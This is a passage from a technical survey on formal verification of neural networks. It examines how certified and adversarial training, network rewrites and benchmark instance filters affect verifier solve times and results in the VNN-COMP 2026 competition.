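If z is above τ, then a = z − τ and b = 0. If z is below τ, then a = 0 and b = τ − z. In both cases a − b = z − τ, so m = max(z, 0), the original neuron's output. But the inputs to a and b cross zero at z = τ, which lies inside the interval, so both neurons are unstable. By default, ReluSplitter chooses neurons that are always on, because these affect the output but require no branching by the verifier.

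Li and Nguyen illustrate this with a neuron whose input is z = x₁ + x₂ + 1, where x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The input lies in [3, 7], so the neuron is always on. With τ = 4.5, the input to a lies in [−1.5, 2.5] and the input to b in [−2.5, 1.5]. The small network that contains this neuron goes from two unstable neurons to four, which raises the upper bound on the number of on-off assignments from 4 to 16. The real increase is smaller, because a and b are never both on. A search that splits on one of them can settle the other at the same time.

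The relaxation also becomes looser. Before the rewrite, the neuron is linear and the verifier represents m = z exactly. After the rewrite, when z is 4.5, the triangle relaxation allows both a and b to take any value from 0 to 0.94. This allows m to be anywhere between 3.56 and 5.44, although its true value is 4.5. In the relaxation, later layers can no longer cancel this neuron exactly against others that depend on the same pixels.

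Interval arithmetic, by contrast, loses no precision. It puts a between 0 and 2.5 and b between 0 and 1.5, so a − b + 4.5 lies between 3 and 7, which is the original interval. This holds for any τ inside the interval, so a property provable with plain IBP on the original network remains provable with plain IBP after the rewrite, however many unstable neurons ReluSplitter has added. Instability slows a verifier only when interval bounds are not enough for the proof. The rewrite should therefore slow verification less for a network trained to have tight IBP bounds than for one whose proofs rely on cancellation.

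In convolutional layers, ReluSplitter has to replace a whole filter because all of the filter's outputs share the same weights and bias. It then searches for the τ that makes the most of these outputs unstable.

Li and Nguyen ran four verifiers on four competition benchmarks whose networks had been rewritten without changing the functions they compute. On fully connected MNIST networks, verification took more than five times as long on average. On OVAL21 and the SRI ResNet benchmark, some problems that had taken less than 120 seconds remained unsolved after 1,200 seconds. Lower robustness cannot explain the slowdown because the functions are identical, so difficulty must depend partly on how a network represents its function.

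This test has a confound, because the rewrite also makes the network larger. ReluSplitter turns each replaced neuron into three, and for every layer it changes, it adds another layer with extra neurons that pass on the outputs of the unchanged ones. A suitable control would use the same construction with τ outside the interval. The control network would have the same added neurons and layers, but a and b would both be stable, so any difference in verification time between it and the split network would come from instability.

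Changing how a network is represented can also help a verifier. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) remove stable ReLUs before verification and rebuild the network as a smaller sequence of layers. This makes the problem smaller but keeps the unstable neurons, which are the main reason verifiers branch.

Troxell and colleagues point out that making ReLUs unstable changes only one source of difficulty. They construct robust networks in which pairs of unstable neurons depend on each other in ways that a relaxation does not capture. One construction uses the difference max(s + b, 0) − max(s + c, 0), where b is larger than c, which can never be negative because both neurons receive the same s. Suppose s lies between −1 and 1, with b = 0.2 and c = −0.2. At s = −0.2, the triangle relaxation allows 0 for the first neuron and 0.32 for the second, so it allows a difference of −0.32. With many such pairs, the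 errors add up. Two networks with the same number of unstable neurons can therefore need very different amounts of search, depending on how the neurons interact.

### How much of the gap these changes account for

Because Xiao and colleagues used the same small MNIST architecture and verifier as Tjeng and colleagues, we can estimate how far sparsity and stability close the gap between adversarial training and bound training at ε = 0.1. Mean solve time is at least 2,970 seconds after plain adversarial training and 0.08 seconds after bound training, a factor of about 37,000. Adding the ℓ1 penalty, both kinds of pruning and the mild stability loss to adversarial training reduces the mean to 0.49 seconds, about 6 times that of bound training.

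The unequal time limits make this estimate uncertain. The last network still had five undecided images, and if each had needed a full hour, the mean would have been 2.2 seconds and the remaining factor 28. Together, the changes account for 68 to 83 per cent of the gap on a logarithmic scale. This range is rough because it compares single networks from two papers and the time for plain adversarial training comes from 100 images.

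It is harder to separate the effects of sparsity and stability. Weight pruning halved solve time but hardly changed the number of unstable neurons. ReLU pruning and the stability loss then cut solve time by another factor of 24, while the number of unstable neurons fell from 503 to 101. Stability therefore seems to matter more here, but the steps may reinforce each other, and nobody ran them in a different order. The ℓ1 penalty, which had the largest effect on the share of cases proved, changed both sparsity and stability.

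The number of unstable neurons cannot explain the remaining factor, because the bound-trained network has slightly more of them, 121 against 101. At the highest weight on the stability loss, the adversarially trained network comes close to the bound-trained one, at roughly 0.1 seconds and a similar test accuracy, but it has only about 45 unstable neurons. Bound training must therefore make the search easier in some other way, most likely through tighter bounds on the margins.

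The stability loss may tighten these bounds too, because it uses interval bounds in training and so rewards narrow intervals as well as stable neurons. The consistency method doesn't use computed bounds, but it also makes the network's output less sensitive to changes in the input. ReluSplitter doesn't change the function a network computes, but it only makes networks harder to verify. A full test would need to rewrite a naturally trained network so that it computes the same function with far fewer unstable neurons.

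## Newer certified training and the return of long solve times

Pure IBP training produces networks that a verifier can check quickly, but it greatly reduces their accuracy. Later certified training methods recover much of that accuracy by tolerating looser bounds, which leaves more of the proof to the exact verifier. On some of the best recent networks, the verifier can run for more than 15 minutes without returning a conclusive result.

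### How later methods loosen IBP

IBP training lowers accuracy because it discourages computations in which positive and negative terms cancel, and training with tighter relaxations has tended to give worse results. The newer methods therefore keep IBP but reduce its influence on the loss. The table gives the best CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, that De Palma and colleagues collected or obtained for four methods.

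| Training | Accuracy, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 68.06 | 56.18 | 48.94 | 34.97 |
| SABR | 79.89 | 63.28 | 52.38 | 35.13 |
| STAPS | 79.76 | 62.98 | 52.82 | 34.65 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 | 63.24 | 53.35 | 35.44 |

At 2/255, the newer methods gain about 12 points of accuracy and 7 points of certified accuracy over IBP. At 8/255, they gain three to four points of accuracy, but certified accuracy hardly changes. These figures are probably slightly optimistic, because researchers in this field usually tune their settings on the same images they evaluate on.

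SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), by Mark Müller and colleagues, first runs an attack and then applies IBP only to a small box of radius λε around the attacked image, shifted where necessary to stay inside the full box. The loss is the adversarial loss at λ = 0, where the small box is a single point, and the full IBP loss at λ = 1. In between, the loss can fall below the worst-case loss L*, because the worst input may lie outside the small box.

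Neuron A from the earlier example shows why this can leave work for the verifier. It has weights (3, −2) and bias −0.3, and its input ranges from −0.3 to 0.7 over the full box around (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1. The attack moves the image to (0.6, 0.4). With λ = 0.4, the small box is centred at (0.56, 0.44) with radius 0.04, and the neuron's input ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The neuron is always on in the small box, so the SABR loss does nothing to make it stable over the full box. An exact verifier has to cover the full box, where the neuron is still unstable.

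TAPS, by Yuhao Mao and colleagues, combines IBP with an attack inside the network. IBP bounds the values at an intermediate layer, and the attack searches the resulting box for a point that gives a high loss when passed through the remaining layers. The box may contain values that no image produces, which raises the loss, and the attack may miss the worst point, which lowers it. STAPS does the same with SABR's smaller box. STAPS's reported training time on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is about eight times that of MTL-IBP, although the two were measured on different hardware.

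### The weight α

MTL-IBP keeps the box at full size and uses the mixed loss described earlier, (1 − α)·L(x_adv) + α·L_ver, with bounds computed by IBP. De Palma and colleagues also tried mixing the margins (CC-IBP) and the logarithms of the losses (Exp-IBP). In these three methods and SABR, one parameter moves the loss continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss. The methods gave similar results after careful tuning, so the choice of formula seems to matter less than being able to choose a point between the two losses.

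Lowering α weakens the incentive to remove slack. In the earlier example of two neurons whose x terms cancel, removing all the slack lowers the IBP loss from 0.974 to 0.474 and leaves the adversarial loss unchanged. The mixed loss falls by α times this 0.5 drop, which is 0.25 at α = 0.5 but only 0.002 at α = 0.004. At the lower α, any other change that reduces the adversarial loss by more than 0.002 lowers the mixed loss more than removing the slack does.

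A small α can still have a large effect, because the IBP loss of a loosely bounded network can be enormous. As an invented example, suppose that an accurate network with loose bounds has an adversarial loss of 0.3 and an IBP loss of 30, while a less accurate network with tight bounds has losses of 0.6 and 0.9. The tight network has the lower mixed loss only when α is above about 0.01. This threshold depends on the size of the IBP loss, so the same α can have different effects in different architectures. Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, used MTL-IBP on an 18-layer residual network with α = 10⁻¹⁵, chosen to minimise the IBP loss on validation images.

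An experiment by De Palma and colleagues also shows that small IBP weights matter. They compared the mixed loss with an estimate of the worst-case loss from branch and bound, which ran for 15 seconds on each margin. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with IBP weights between 0.001 and 0.03, the mixed losses that best balanced accuracy and robustness were on average higher than this estimate. The estimate is itself an upper bound on L*, so the mixed loss overstated the worst case even with these small weights. Part of the excess may come from the attack, which searched a box with about twice the target radius.

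### Which verifier can prove the result

The effect of α on verification is clearest when several verifiers check the same network. De Palma and colleagues used IBP, the better of IBP and CROWN, and branch and bound with up to 1,800 seconds per image. CROWN is an incomplete verifier that passes linear bounds through the network instead of intervals. All the networks use the CNN-7 design, which has five convolutional and two fully connected layers. TinyImageNet consists of small photographs in 200 classes, and ImageNet64 is a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. The last three columns give the percentage of images certified.

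| Dataset and radius | α in MTL-IBP | IBP | CROWN or IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.01 | 96.67 | 97.17 | 98.38 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.08 | 92.45 | 92.45 | 93.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.004 | 0.00 | 51.35 | 63.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 34.64 | 34.64 | 35.44 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 23.65 | 26.09 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.05 | 1.41 | 10.87 | 12.13 |

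On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, IBP alone certifies only 0.8 percentage points fewer images than branch and bound. At 2/255, IBP certifies none, although the training loss included IBP bounds. CROWN certifies 51.35 per cent of the images at this radius, and branch and bound certifies another 11.89 percentage points, almost a fifth of all the images certified.

The rows differ in more than α, so the table does not isolate its effect. For example, the MNIST networks were trained on larger boxes than they were tested on (a radius of 0.2 for a test radius of 0.1), which may explain why IBP still certifies most images at α = 0.01.

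A sweep over α on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images comes closer to a controlled experiment. As α rose, accuracy on unchanged images fell steadily, and the share of images that IBP could certify generally rose, although MTL-IBP at 8/255 was an exception. The share certified by branch and bound could rise and then fall. De Palma and colleagues expect networks trained with α close to 0 to be hard to verify even for exact verifiers, since their training is almost purely adversarial. The sweep measured the share of images each verifier could certify, but not solve times or the number of unstable neurons.

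The CTBENCH comparison by Mao and colleagues measures instability in tuned networks rather than across a range of weights. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of neurons that IBP could not prove stable was 2.7 times as high after MTL-IBP training as after IBP training, while the share that sampling found to switch was only 1.6 times as high. Compared with IBP training, MTL-IBP therefore seems to reduce provable stability more than actual stability. In a CNN-7 for CIFAR-10, which has about 230,000 ReLUs, IBP would fail to prove about 7,900 neurons stable after MTL-IBP training and 2,900 after IBP training. The small convolutional network in Tjeng and colleagues' early comparison had only 4,804 ReLUs, so the longer solve times also reflect larger networks.

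The adversarial part of the loss also contributes to certification. At 2/255, De Palma and colleagues replaced the attacked image with the original, so that the loss mixed natural training with IBP. Certified accuracy fell from 63.24 to 36.09 per cent, even though they had raised α to 0.01 to make verification easier. Accuracy on unchanged images rose only from 80.11 to 81.22 per cent. These figures do not show how much of the drop in certified accuracy came from vulnerable images and how much from robust images that the verifier could not certify.

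### Tuning up to the verifier's limit

The best α depends on the verifier that will check the finished network. De Palma and colleagues advise choosing the value that makes the network verifiable with that verifier while preserving as much accuracy as possible. A more precise verifier allows a smaller α and therefore a more accurate network. Researchers who tune for both accuracy and certified accuracy will thus tend to respond to better verifiers by training networks that are harder to verify. This would explain why solve times can grow again even as verifiers get faster.

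The amount of computation verification needs can also limit the training methods that researchers try. On ImageNet64, De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound only on networks with α of at least 0.05 because it required so much computation. They suspect that lower values of α would have given a better balance of accuracy and robustness.

### Six networks and 60,000 queries

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark measures how often a current verifier fails on such networks. Konstantin Kaulen proposed it for the 2026 verification competition, and Ladner and colleagues describe it in their report. It contains six CNN-7 networks, three of them in a wider version, which Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP using CTRAIN, a certified training library he developed with Holger Hoos. He then ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds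 per image. All figures in the table are percentages, except the timeout counts in brackets. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 (658) | 66.04–72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 (1,433) | 60.28–74.61 |
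| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 (134) | 35.49–36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 (132) | 34.60–35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 (236) | 27.81–30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 (401) | 28.35–32.36 |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (4.99 per cent) timed out. If each ran to its limit, these queries took about 35 days of computing time. Nearly half of the timeouts came from one network, the wide CNN-7 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

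The timeout rates fit the earlier results. At 8/255, where De Palma and colleagues had found that IBP proved almost everything, only about 1.3 per cent of the queries time out. At 2/255, where many proofs needed branch and bound, the rates are 6.58 and 14.33 per cent. But the benchmark description does not give the weights α, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the radii is due to α. For the same reason, the wide network's higher rate at 2/255 may not be due to its width alone.

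### Two networks that certified accuracy cannot rank

Because of the timeouts, it is unclear whether the standard or the wide CNN-7 is more robust at 2/255. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but a timed-out image may be robust or vulnerable. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent for the standard network and between 60.28 and 74.61 per cent for the wide one, and these ranges overlap.

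These ranges assume that the certified share counts every timeout as a failure to certify. Ladner and colleagues do not say this explicitly, but it is the usual definition, and their totals are consistent with it. For every network, the certified and timed-out shares add up to less than the accuracy, as they must under this definition, because a misclassified image is already a counterexample without any change and so should not time out.

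If the certified share were instead calculated over decided images only, excluding timeouts, the standard network's range would be about 61.7 to 68.3 per cent and the wide network's 51.6 to 66.0 per cent. These ranges also overlap, so the ranking would still be undecided.

The verifier also finds counterexamples for about as many correctly classified images in the standard network as in the wide one. Their share, which is the accuracy minus the certified and timed-out shares, is 10.92 per cent for the standard network and 10.76 per cent for the wide one. Since the wide network classifies more images correctly, its lower certified accuracy comes from its timeouts. Assuming the same proportion of timed-out images is robust in both networks, the wide network is more robust overall if that proportion exceeds about 74 per cent.

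The TinyImageNet networks have the same problem, with overlapping ranges of 27.81 to 30.17 and 28.35 to 32.36 per cent. At 8/255 the ranges also overlap, but they are narrow enough that the two networks can differ by at most about two points. A difference in certified accuracy between two training methods is hard to interpret when it is smaller than the share of timeouts.

### The 60 competition problems

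The competition used only 60 of the 60,000 queries. Kaulen sorted each network's queries by the time α,β-CROWN had needed and sampled ten: two that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. Timeouts make up 30 per cent of the selection but 5 per cent of all the queries, so the competition results do not measure how often verification fails on these networks.

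The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for each verifier.

| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 44 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 56 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Agate also received three penalties for incorrect results. ACT and CORA entered the benchmark but are missing from its results, which under the report's conventions means they timed out on every problem.

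SuperSimple is a basic program that runs an attack and then tries two kinds of incomplete bound, without any branching. On the new benchmark, it found as many counterexamples as the two leading verifiers, but its bounds proved none of the problems. On the older CORA benchmark, they proved 21 problems, while the leaders proved 25. The comparison is imperfect because the new benchmark deliberately includes many slow problems and SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

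α,β-CROWN settled 38 problems, four fewer than the 42 it had settled when Kaulen selected them. The competition allowed six hours for the whole benchmark, an average of 360 seconds per problem instead of 1,000, so it may have run out of time on some of the slower ones. The totals do not reveal whether any verifier solved a problem that had originally timed out.

### Where the old claim still holds

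"Certifiably trained" covers a range of networks. At one end are pure IBP networks and mixtures in which the IBP term dominates, for which little search is needed beyond the training bounds. The old claim that certifiably trained networks are easy to verify holds best for these, and it still largely holds for the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. For both of Kaulen's networks at that radius, the verifier proved 96 per cent of the images it did not refute.

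At 2/255, the same calculation gives 91 per cent for the standard CNN-7 and 81 per cent for the wide one. Most images are still provable, but users can no longer count on a verdict for every image within 1,000 seconds.

As α approaches zero, the training approaches adversarial training. For Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, the share was 24 per cent after adversarial training and zero after natural training. These figures are not a baseline for Kaulen's networks, because Croce and colleagues used a smaller network, an older verifier and a limit of 120 seconds. The benchmark has no naturally or adversarially trained CNN-7, so its timeouts show that some certifiably trained networks are hard to verify, but not that they are as hard as ordinary ones. The older figures suggest that a large gap remains.

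Some researchers use these losses without aiming for proofs. Durand adds an IBP term to adversarial training to improve robustness against attacks and to prevent catastrophic overfitting, a failure that can occur when training uses single-step attacks. The name of the loss is therefore a poor guide to verification time. The share of images that incomplete bounds can prove robust at the intended radius is a better guide and is quick to compute.

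## Which networks enter verification benchmarks

Training greatly affects verification time, so a verifier's benchmark results depend partly on how the benchmark's networks were trained. The best-known benchmarks come from VNN-COMP, a verifier competition held every year since 2020. If most of its networks are easy to verify, high scores are only weak evidence that the same verifiers could handle ordinary networks.

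### How networks get into the competition

Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 rules, under which a proposer supplies networks, properties to check and a time limit for each instance (one property of one network). The limits for a whole benchmark may total at most six hours, so a set of 100 instances allows 216 seconds each. Two of the 2026 benchmarks exceed the cap, at 11.5 and 15 hours. A verifier gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing for an undecided instance. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best verifier has 100.

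An instance that no verifier decides uses up time without affecting the ranking. Counterexamples affect the ranking less than proofs do, because many of them are easy to find. On the main track in 2026, the basic program SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 27 per cent as many proofs (544 against 1,982). To separate good verifiers from mediocre ones, a proposer needs true properties that some verifier can prove within minutes, and naturally trained image classifiers have few such properties.

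The time cap has shaped some benchmarks. Verifying ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, originally took between seconds and days per property, and some runs never finished. The limit is now 116 seconds per property. A benchmark of CIFAR-100 classifiers (small photographs in 100 classes) was reused after the 2022 competition with what its proposers call reduced complexity, keeping two medium-sized networks out of four.

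The teams that enter verifiers also vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the participants go into the regular track, and other benchmarks with at least one vote go into a separately scored extended track. The 2026 results give little sign that teams voted out benchmarks their verifiers could not solve, though in principle they could have. A traffic-sign benchmark made the regular track although only three of the 13 verifiers decided any of its instances. Of the six benchmarks in the extended track, four were available only in a new file format, so compatibility may have mattered more than difficulty.

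Proposing a benchmark influences the selection more directly than voting for one. Members of teams that entered a verifier in 2026 proposed at least 13 of the 23 benchmarks with published descriptions, and the α,β-CROWN team alone proposed seven. Developers know what their own verifier can handle and may propose problems that suit it, though they may also choose problems that expose its weaknesses.

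The documented changes since 2020 mostly concern size, format and scoring. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) notes that networks and specifications grew larger and more complex every year up to 2022, and that industry submitted some of the benchmarks. By the second competition, twelve teams were taking part and the organisers were running all the tools on standard hardware (Bak, Liu and Johnson, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, 2021). In 2024 the organisers introduced a regular track, with 12 benchmarks, and an extended track, with eight, and stopped awarding extra points for speed (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024). In 2025 the regular track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track nine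 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 they had 24 and six.

### The 2026 benchmarks by training method

The table covers 20 of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track. The other four consist of artificial or deliberately altered networks. "Unknown" means Ladner and colleagues give no training method, although the benchmark's own files may include one. The last column shows how many instances α,β-CROWN proved and refuted, followed by the total.

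| Benchmark and task | Inputs | Training | Choice of instances | Proved / refuted / total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 3,072 | Stated: used CROWN bounds, loss not named | Dropped if CROWN proves them; about 18% have counterexamples | 127 / 33 / 200 |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | 9,408 | Unknown | Similar to CIFAR-100 | 139 / 38 / 200 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | Stated: PGD, one network with a small IBP term | Dropped if PGD breaks them or a simple bound proves them | 123 / 0 / 200 |
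| Challenging Certified Training, image classification | 3,072 or more | Stated: MTL-IBP | Sampled by earlier solve time | 27 / 11 / 60 |
| CORA, image classification | 784 or 3,072 | Stated: standard, IBP and set-based | No filter described | 25 / 127 / 180 |
| YOLO, object detection | 8,112 | Stated: adversarial with ℓ1 penalty | No filter described | 66 / 0 / 72 |
| Traffic signs, image classification | 2,700 to 12,288 | Unknown | Random images at five radii | 0 / 36 / 45 |
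| VGG16, image classification | 150,528 | Unknown | Random images and pixels | 18 / 0 / 18 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects under camera motion | 5,376 | Unknown | Correct before the camera moves | 93 / 6 / 100 |
| Distribution shift, sheared digits | 792 | Unknown | No filter described | 64 / 8 / 72 |
| MalBeWare, malware classification | About 4,000 | Unknown | Unknown | 121 / 29 / 150 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 30 | Stated: PGD on the regions to verify | Random | 418 / 662 / 1,080 |
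| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 5 | Unknown | Ten fixed properties | 139 / 47 / 186 |
| Collins RUL, remaining life of aircraft parts | 400 to 800 | Unknown | Includes random test points | 45 / 17 / 62 |
| NN4Sys, databases and video streaming | 1 to 308 | Unknown | Varied difficulty | 194 / 0 / 194 |
| ml4acopf, power grids | 22 to 402 | Unknown | Adjusted so that a simple attack fails | 62 / 6 / 69 |
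| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a drone controller | 6 | Stated: certified training | Random regions | 68 / 12 / 80 |
| cersyve, safety certificates for control | 2 to 6 | Stated in part: pre-trained and fine-tuned versions | Whole state space | 6 / 6 / 12 |
| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing | 4 | Unknown | One property per local linear model | 59 / 1 / 60 |
| cGAN, image generation | 5 | Stated: conditional adversarial generation | No filter described | 8 / 12 / 21 |

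The entry for CIFAR-100 is based on its proposers' parenthetical remark that CROWN, which they also use as a filter, "is used during training". This implies some form of bound training. The TinyImageNet network comes from the same team and the same 2022 competition, so it was probably trained similarly, but its description does not mention training.

Of the 20 benchmarks, 11 have no stated training method, so any overall count of robustly trained networks would be a guess. Among the benchmarks that check image networks against pixel changes, five have a stated method, and all five include networks trained with adversarial or bound training. Of these, only CORA also includes networks with standard training, which make up a third of its networks.

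The traffic-sign networks may show what a benchmark looks like without robust training. Their proposers describe training them for 30 epochs and mention no defence against attacks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no verifier proved robustness for any of them. But the networks are binarised, which most of the verifiers cannot handle well, and some of the radii are large, so the lack of robust training may not be the main reason for these results.

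### Few inputs instead of robust training

When a network has only a few inputs, splitting the input box can make verification practical however the network was trained. Halving every side of the box halves the width of every interval in the first layer, so neurons become stable as the boxes shrink. One such split produces 32 smaller boxes for five inputs, but more than 10^900 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

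The results fit this explanation. Three verifiers decided all 186 ACAS Xu instances, and nine decided all 60 in LinearizeNN, whose network has only four inputs. Some benchmarks have more inputs but vary only a few of them. The robustness properties in Collins RUL, for example, perturb two to 16 of 400 to 800 inputs, and seven verifiers decided all of its instances.

The training method is unknown for most control and systems benchmarks, so they cannot be assumed to use ordinary training. Two of the control benchmarks contain networks that their developers trained with verification in mind. The LSNC-ReLU drone controller was trained with CT-BaB, a certified training method that includes branch and bound. Its developers also replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network, so that ReLU is the only nonlinear function the verifier has to handle. The cersyve benchmark provides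 a pre-trained and a fine-tuned network for each control task, and the software behind it includes adversarial and verification-guided training. The leading verifiers proved six of its 12 instances and refuted the other six. This is consistent with fine-tuning making the property true, but the totals do not show which networks passed.

### VGG16 and the size of the property

VGG16 looks like a strong counterexample to the idea that only specially trained image networks can be verified. It is an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and its benchmark description mentions no robust training. α,β-CROWN still proved all 18 properties, and three other verifiers proved 15 or 16.

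However, the properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. With a single-pixel change, most of the network is stable regardless of training. The first layer of VGG16 applies 64 3×3 filters at every position in the image, so one pixel can affect at most nine positions in each filter's output, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The other neurons receive the same input throughout the box. The affected area grows from layer to layer, but the verifier starts with very little uncertainty.

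A property that perturbs every pixel can also be easy to verify if the changes are small enough. The benchmark description doesn't give the size of the changes, or how many of the 18 instances perturb only a few pixels. The results show that verifiers can process a network of this size, but without those details they are poor evidence that such a network can be verified at the radii common in robustness research.

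MetaRoom also shows that parameter count and number of inputs are not good measures of difficulty without the size of the allowed change. Its properties allow every pixel to vary, but only as much as it would if a camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by a tiny fraction of a degree. α,β-CROWN decided 99 of the 100 instances.

### Why proposers use robustly trained networks

The CORA team chose two of its three training methods to make verification easier. The safeNLP team used adversarial training to make its networks more robust on the regions to be verified, each of which contains sentences with nearly the same meaning. Kaulen, by contrast, used certified training to get hard instances from networks whose developers need the proofs.

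The reasons for changes in architecture are often more explicit. The α,β-CROWN team made its vision transformers shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify, and replaced the backbone of its YOLO network with a much smaller one "for simplicity of verification". In its description of the transformers, the team calls the IBP term a regulariser, with a weight of 0.01 on one network and zero on the other, but does not explain why both networks needed PGD training. The YOLO description also gives no reason for combining adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty, although Xiao and colleagues had found that this combination makes verification much faster.

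The idea that proposers choose robust training because verifiers would time out on ordinary networks is therefore mostly an inference from the scoring rules and the earlier experiments. Another, simpler explanation is that people who want a robustness guarantee have good reason to train for robustness first, since trying to prove a false property is pointless.

### What instance filters do to the results

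Several proposers choose a network and then remove its easiest instances. For the vision transformers, the proposers first removed every test image for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, then every image that a simple CROWN-like bound could prove robust. They kept 100 of the remaining images per network, chosen at random. The remaining instances are hard for their network, but that network may still be much easier to verify than a naturally trained one.

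Filtering makes the share of instances solved a poor measure of how verifiable a network is. In this invented example, the same filter applies to two networks tested on 1,000 images each.

| | Bound-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped: attack succeeds | 350 | 300 |
| Dropped: simple bound succeeds | 550 | 0 |
| Left in the benchmark | 100 | 700 |
| Of these, proved by the full verifier | 50 | 350 |
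| Solved in the benchmark | 50% | 50% |
| Decided over all images | 95% | 65% |

Both networks have the same benchmark result, although the second has seven times as many undecided images. If a share h of the images survives the filter and the verifier decides a share s of those, it decides 1 − h(1 − s) of all images. On the transformers, α,β-CROWN decided 61.5 per cent of the instances that survived the filter. The overall figure would be about 92 per cent if a fifth of all images had survived, and 77 per cent if three-fifths had. The benchmark description doesn't give the surviving share.

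Selection has a similar effect in Challenging Certified Training, where α,β-CROWN decided 95 per cent of the queries before selection and 63 per cent in the competition. Selection can also distort the comparison between training methods. If the IBP term made one of the two transformers easier to verify with simple bounds, the filter removed the images on which the term helped most.

The CIFAR-100 filter uses the same kind of bound as the training, so it discards every image for which the training fully succeeded. The benchmark then tests whether a more powerful verifier can prove the remaining instances. SuperSimple, which uses the same kind of bound, proved none of the 200, though this may be partly because it ran without a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN proved 127. On MalBeWare, SuperSimple proved 120 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so that benchmark hardly requires a search.

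Some selection procedures keep easy instances. safeNLP used random sampling, and 61 per cent of its properties have counterexamples even though its networks were adversarially trained. Verifiers can score well on such a benchmark largely by searching for counterexamples, so the solved percentages of safeNLP and the transformer benchmark measure quite different abilities.

### Filters can hide wrong proofs

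When proposers remove every image that an attack can break, they also remove most of the instances that could expose a faulty verifier. A verifier that wrongly reports a proof loses points only if someone produces a counterexample. Troxell and colleagues write that the competition settles disagreements by majority vote, but the published rules for 2024 to 2026 require a valid counterexample from the verifier that claims one exists.

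On the transformer benchmark in 2026, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the next best verifier proved 123. No verifier found a counterexample, so ACT got full marks and α,β-CROWN's score fell to 61.5. ACT's reported proofs may be correct, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the transformer results provide no independent check.

Brix and colleagues describe an earlier case on the same benchmark, in which the α,β-CROWN team discovered a fault in the 2024 competition version of Marabou, another verifier. Marabou passed part of the problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed even where counterexamples were expected. A verifier that accepts such an answer will certify a network that is not robust.

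*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this by hiding known counterexamples in its networks. Each network is trained to give wrong answers at chosen points and correct, robust answers at most other inputs, so that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find the errors. A verifier then has to start its actual proof procedure, and any proof it reports for such an instance must be wrong. The original collection has 26 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, with 206 hidden counterexamples.

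The 2026 competition included a smaller version with two networks and 60 instances. SuperSimple's attack found none of the counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, gave one, its only wrong answer in the regular track. That answer kept it out of first place on the benchmark. It scored 440 points with 59 correct results, while Vibecheck scored 530 with 53.

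### Robust instances with known answers

Hidden counterexamples reveal false proofs, but they do not measure how well a verifier can prove true properties. VeriStress-GT, a framework Troxell and colleagues introduced in 2026, generates networks that are robust by construction. Users can make the proof harder step by step without changing the right answer. The framework's nine construction methods cover fully connected, convolutional, attention-based and polynomial networks.

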